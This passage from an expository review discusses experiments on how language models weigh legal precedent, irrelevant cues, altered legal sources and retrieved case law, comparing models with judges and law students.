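She couldn't tell Model A from Model C using only the plain case. Some drop in the loan case is acceptable, because a court may distinguish an earlier ruling, though it often doesn't have to. She should also try adding a legally irrelevant fact, such as that the recipient has since moved house. If the ruling loses as much of its effect there as in the loan case, the model is reacting to any difference, relevant or not.

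### A war-crimes appeal with the precedent reversed

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, ran an experiment that resembles the plain case. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a simulated appeal drawn from a real case at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The model had to affirm or reverse the lower court's decision.

The researchers varied whether the precedent supported or conflicted with the lower court's decision, and whether the materials portrayed the defendant sympathetically or unsympathetically. The defendant's portrayal should make no legal difference. These variations produced four versions of the appeal. Because each precedent appeared with both kinds of defendant, the researchers could estimate the effects of precedent and sympathy separately.

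This is a contradiction test because the precedent was changed so that it supported the other side, while the dispute stayed the same. The new precedent would have given a lawyer who accepted its authority a reason to change her verdict. When Sadhu and colleagues replaced one human rights article with another, the legal question changed too, so a different verdict was hard to interpret.

GPT-4o responded strongly to the precedent, and the defendant's portrayal did not affect its decisions. Mousicos (2025) reports in *Study*, a news article for the technology site Tech.co, that the model followed the law in over 90 per cent of cases. If that means it decided as the precedent directed, and did so equally often whether the precedent favoured affirming or reversing, then switching the precedent moved the share of affirmances from about 90 to about 10 per cent. The article doesn't define the figure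 or break it down by condition, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

### Judges and students on the same appeal

Posner and Saran took the experiment from *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016), in which US federal judges had 55 minutes to decide the appeal. The briefs focused on one easily understood issue of law. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) compared the judges with students from elite US law schools.

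| Who decided | Effect of the precedent | Effect of the defendant's portrayal |
|---|---|---|
| 31 federal judges | None detected | Affirmance rates differed by 45 per cent |
| 91 law students | Strong | Not strong |
| GPT-4o | Strong | Not strong |

With about 15 judges for each precedent, the 95 per cent interval for the difference in affirmance rates extends about 35 percentage points either way, so the study could have missed a fairly large effect of precedent. The evidence that the judges differed from the students is stronger, because Spamann and Klöhn strongly rejected the hypothesis that the two groups decided alike. The groups also differed in which documents they looked at and in the reasons they wrote.

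The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, which had no detectable effect on their decisions, along with other legal and policy considerations. Discussing the precedent wasn't necessarily dishonest, since a judge who declines to follow a case has to explain why. But the judges didn't mention the defendant's characteristics, so readers couldn't learn from the opinions that the defendant's portrayal had mattered most.

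### How much weight did that precedent deserve?

Spamann and Klöhn describe the precedent in their experiment as weak, so a judge who gave it little weight may have been right. If so, GPT-4o's strong response may have been excessive, much as Model A's would be. Law professors the researchers surveyed had expected the precedent to matter more than the defendant's characteristics, which suggests they thought it deserved some weight, but nobody established how much it deserved.

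In *I'll Be the Judge of That!* (2025), Norton and Rapoport, a bankruptcy judge and a law professor, quote two arguments from *Judge AI* for preferring human judges to GPT-4o. The first is that human judges can depart from rules when following them would lead to a bad result. The second is that GPT-4o decided much as students did, so it must be worse than professional judges unless students are better judges than professionals.

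Neither argument fits this appeal very well. If the judges departed from the precedent, they did so in favour of a defendant whom the researchers had made likeable in legally irrelevant ways, which doesn't look like avoiding a bad result. And professionals can be better judges than students overall without being better at resisting sympathy. Judge Norton herself says she is bound to follow the law even when it forces her to create a bad precedent, though she might add a footnote saying she dislikes the result.

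Human judges also make a poor standard for how much precedent should count. Holste and Spamann (2023), in *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making*, reviewed experiments on judging and found few that directly tested the effect of law. In those few, the effect was "puzzlingly weak". Holste and Spamann also warn against attributing to law whatever sympathy or politics doesn't explain, since something else could be the cause.

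Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by telling it to consider sympathy. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Claude drafted and they lightly edited, reports that the model sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. The summary suggests that this formalism is embedded in the model's architecture. The failed prompts don't show that, because training on legal opinions that rarely mention sympathy could produce the same behaviour.

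All of this concerns one appeal. Running the model many times gives a better estimate for that appeal, but a different precedent or area of law could produce a different result. GPT-4o is also old, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the precedent test on newer models. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports an April 2026 lecture in which Posner described another experiment, on which jurisdiction's law should govern a dispute. Language models applied the rules consistently and without mistakes, while human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made legal or factual errors. That supports the idea that models can follow legal rules closely, but it doesn't test how they treat a weak precedent or one that a lawyer could distinguish.

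### Cues that should carry no weight

GPT-4o's indifference to sympathy might suggest that models follow the law and ignore everything else. Tests on newer models suggest otherwise.

*AFL-Law* took 100 Indian Supreme Court cases and added an expert cue that favoured one side but had no legal relevance, so it should not have changed any verdicts. The cue changed 37 per cent of the verdicts from Grok 4-3 and 33 per cent of those from Llama 4. A separate test reframed the case persuasively in one side's favour. Grok 4-20-R changed its verdict in all 100 cases, and GPT-5.4 in 71 or 76, depending on how much reasoning it did.

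These figures show that something presented as authoritative can change a verdict without giving a legal reason for the change. They don't measure how often a model would follow an irrelevant past case, because an expert cue isn't a precedent. Some verdicts might have changed anyway if the same prompt had been run again. But translating the cases into Hindi, Chinese or Spanish generally affected the verdicts less than the expert cues did, so random variation and sensitivity to any edit probably don't explain the whole effect.

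The higher figure for GPT-5.4, 76 per cent, came from the setting with more reasoning. *AFL-Law* treats this as a sign that reasoning made the problem worse, but the difference is five cases out of 100. If the two sets of verdicts were independent, chance could easily produce a gap that large. The better-supported finding is that extra reasoning didn't solve the problem.

Traits of the people involved can matter too. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five models from 2025, including ChatGPT 5 Thinking and Claude Sonnet 4. The models showed a smaller halo effect than humans: a favourable but irrelevant trait, such as high social status, did less to soften their judgment of guilt or punishment. But they showed a larger virtuous victim effect, the tendency to think better of someone's character because that person has been wronged. Models can evidently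 be less swayed than humans by one irrelevant trait and more swayed by another, so the result for sympathy in a single appeal shouldn't be generalized to all such traits.

### Misleading legal sources

An irrelevant expert remark is fairly easy to recognise. An altered or superseded statute or judgment is harder to recognise because it looks like a source the model should follow. When Molfetta and colleagues changed the texts of EU acts to suggest wrong answers, models tended to rely too much on the altered texts.

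Molfetta and colleagues also compared law with medicine. Verified sources reliably helped medical models, but legal models struggled to tell useful retrieved citations from misleading ones. The legal models were overconfident when the context contained misleading changes, and superficial formatting affected their answers. The larger models relied more on altered texts. The researchers link this to better instruction-following, which may make these models defer more readily to whatever text they are given.

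The contrast with medicine may be weaker evidence about legal skill than it first appears. Medical facts change slowly, so a model can often check a medical claim against what it learned in training, but a regulation may have changed since then, so deferring to the supplied text is often sensible. This only partly justifies the models' deference, because they also trusted false references that conflicted with what they already knew.

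Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models treat law as unstructured text rather than as binding precedent. This fits their results, since a reader who understood the hierarchy of legal sources should notice when an altered text ranks one act above another for no reason. But their questions were about legislation, and a model that struggles to identify which regulation is in force could still identify that a past refund involved different facts.

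### When more law leads to worse verdicts

Retrieved law can mislead a model even if nobody has tampered with it. In *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) tested whether legal doctrine keeps a model's verdicts close to a court's. They used 13 recent European Court of Human Rights cases on freedom of assembly, which Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects. Each model read the Court's short summary of the facts, decided whether the country had violated Article 11, and wrote a justification. A verdict counted as correct if it matched the Court's.

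The researchers compared six conditions. In the first, the model had only the facts, and in the second it also had an explanation of the four stages of an Article 11 analysis. The next two used retrieval. One supplied up to 20 passages from the Court's guide to its own case law, and the other drew on a knowledge graph that linked each stage of the analysis to legal tests, questions and precedents. The last two combined these sources. One placed them side by side, and the other had GPT-5 turn them into an outline of the questions to answer and the precedents to consider. The outline was not supposed to suggest a verdict.

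Explaining the four stages raised average accuracy by 2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Retrieval helped more on average, but its effect varied greatly between models.

| Share of verdicts that matched the Court's | Facts only | With retrieved passages | With the outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.1% | 100% | 84.7% |
| GPT-4o | 76.9% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 76.9% | 61.5% | 100% |
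| GPT-5, high reasoning | 84.7% | 53.9% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.5% | 46.1% | 84.6% |

With high reasoning, GPT-5 matched the Court in about 11 of the 13 cases from the facts alone, but in only about 7 with the passages. A removal test would therefore show that the passages affected some verdicts, and in this case their influence was harmful. With the outline, the same model matched the Court every time, which suggests that it had gone wrong in how it used the law it had retrieved.

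The gains have other possible explanations. The Court's guide dates from 2025, and the test cases are later than October 2023, so the guide could have revealed how some of them ended unless the researchers removed any discussion of those cases. GPT-5's training data might also have included some of the outcomes, which could have influenced the outline. The Court may have found violations in most of the cases, and then anything that made a model more likely to find a violation would have raised its accuracy. The analysis has 4,914 observations, but they all come from 13 cases.

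The researchers also scored the written justifications, partly on how well they used precedent. When given retrieved passages, Gemini 3 Pro and the two versions of GPT-5 scored highest, but their verdicts matched the Court's least often. Scores for use of precedent rose with retrieval, so an auditor who judged these opinions by their writing and citations might have trusted the wrong models. Engel and colleagues also assessed whether verdicts that differed from the Court's were defensible on the short summary of facts, so not every mismatch is necessarily a mistake.

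Their experiment can't show how a model treats a contrary precedent, because they supplied many sources at once and compared only the final verdict with the Court's. If GPT-5 got a case wrong, it may have given one old judgment too much weight, missed a reason to distinguish it, or misread the general test. Researchers would need to remove or reverse individual precedents to tell which.

### Why some tests find obedience and others find little effect

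GPT-4o followed a precedent closely in the war-crimes appeal, but in Sadhu and colleagues' tests, changing a precedent's name affected only about one choice in nine. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the gap, and researchers have directly tested only some of those differences.

| How the tests differ | Larger effect | Smaller effect | Compared in one experiment? |
|---|---|---|---|
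| What changes | What the source says | Only its name | No |
| Where the content comes from | The prompt | The model's training | Not for precedents |
| How close the new case is | 11.5 points on close refund claims | 4.0 points on mostly clear ones | Yes |
| How similar the past cases are | 42.7 points with near-copies | 9.0 points with borrowed cases | Yes |

The difference between content and name seems the most likely explanation for the legal results. A name adds little if the surrounding passage already contains the rule, as it often does in the excerpts Sadhu and colleagues used. In Posner and Saran's appeal, the precedent changed which side it supported. But the two experiments also used different models and tasks, so comparing them can't establish that the difference between content and name was the cause.

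How much weight a model gives a precedent is also hard to separate from where it gets the precedent's content. A name alone can help a model only if it remembers the case, so a test that changes names also tests memory. Arvin's larger experiment, in which fictitious names barely lowered accuracy, suggests that memory of the cases contributed little to those answers. It doesn't show what a model would do if a remembered precedent and a supplied one supported opposite verdicts. Abbas and colleagues found that a small model usually followed supplied text over its memory, but they tested dates and other facts in ordinary documents.

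The evidence on close cases is more direct, though it comes from refund requests. Borrowed precedents affected close requests more than clear ones, but near-copies still moved GPT-5.6 Luna's approval rate by 27.2 points on requests it otherwise decided consistently.

Whether a smaller effect on clear cases is good depends on the precedent's authority. If the written rules settle a refund claim, a past approval that broke them shouldn't change the verdict, so Luna's 27-point effect when the outcome was wrong is a sign of trouble. A binding court decision should have its largest effect on clear cases, where the model would otherwise have confidently decided the other way.
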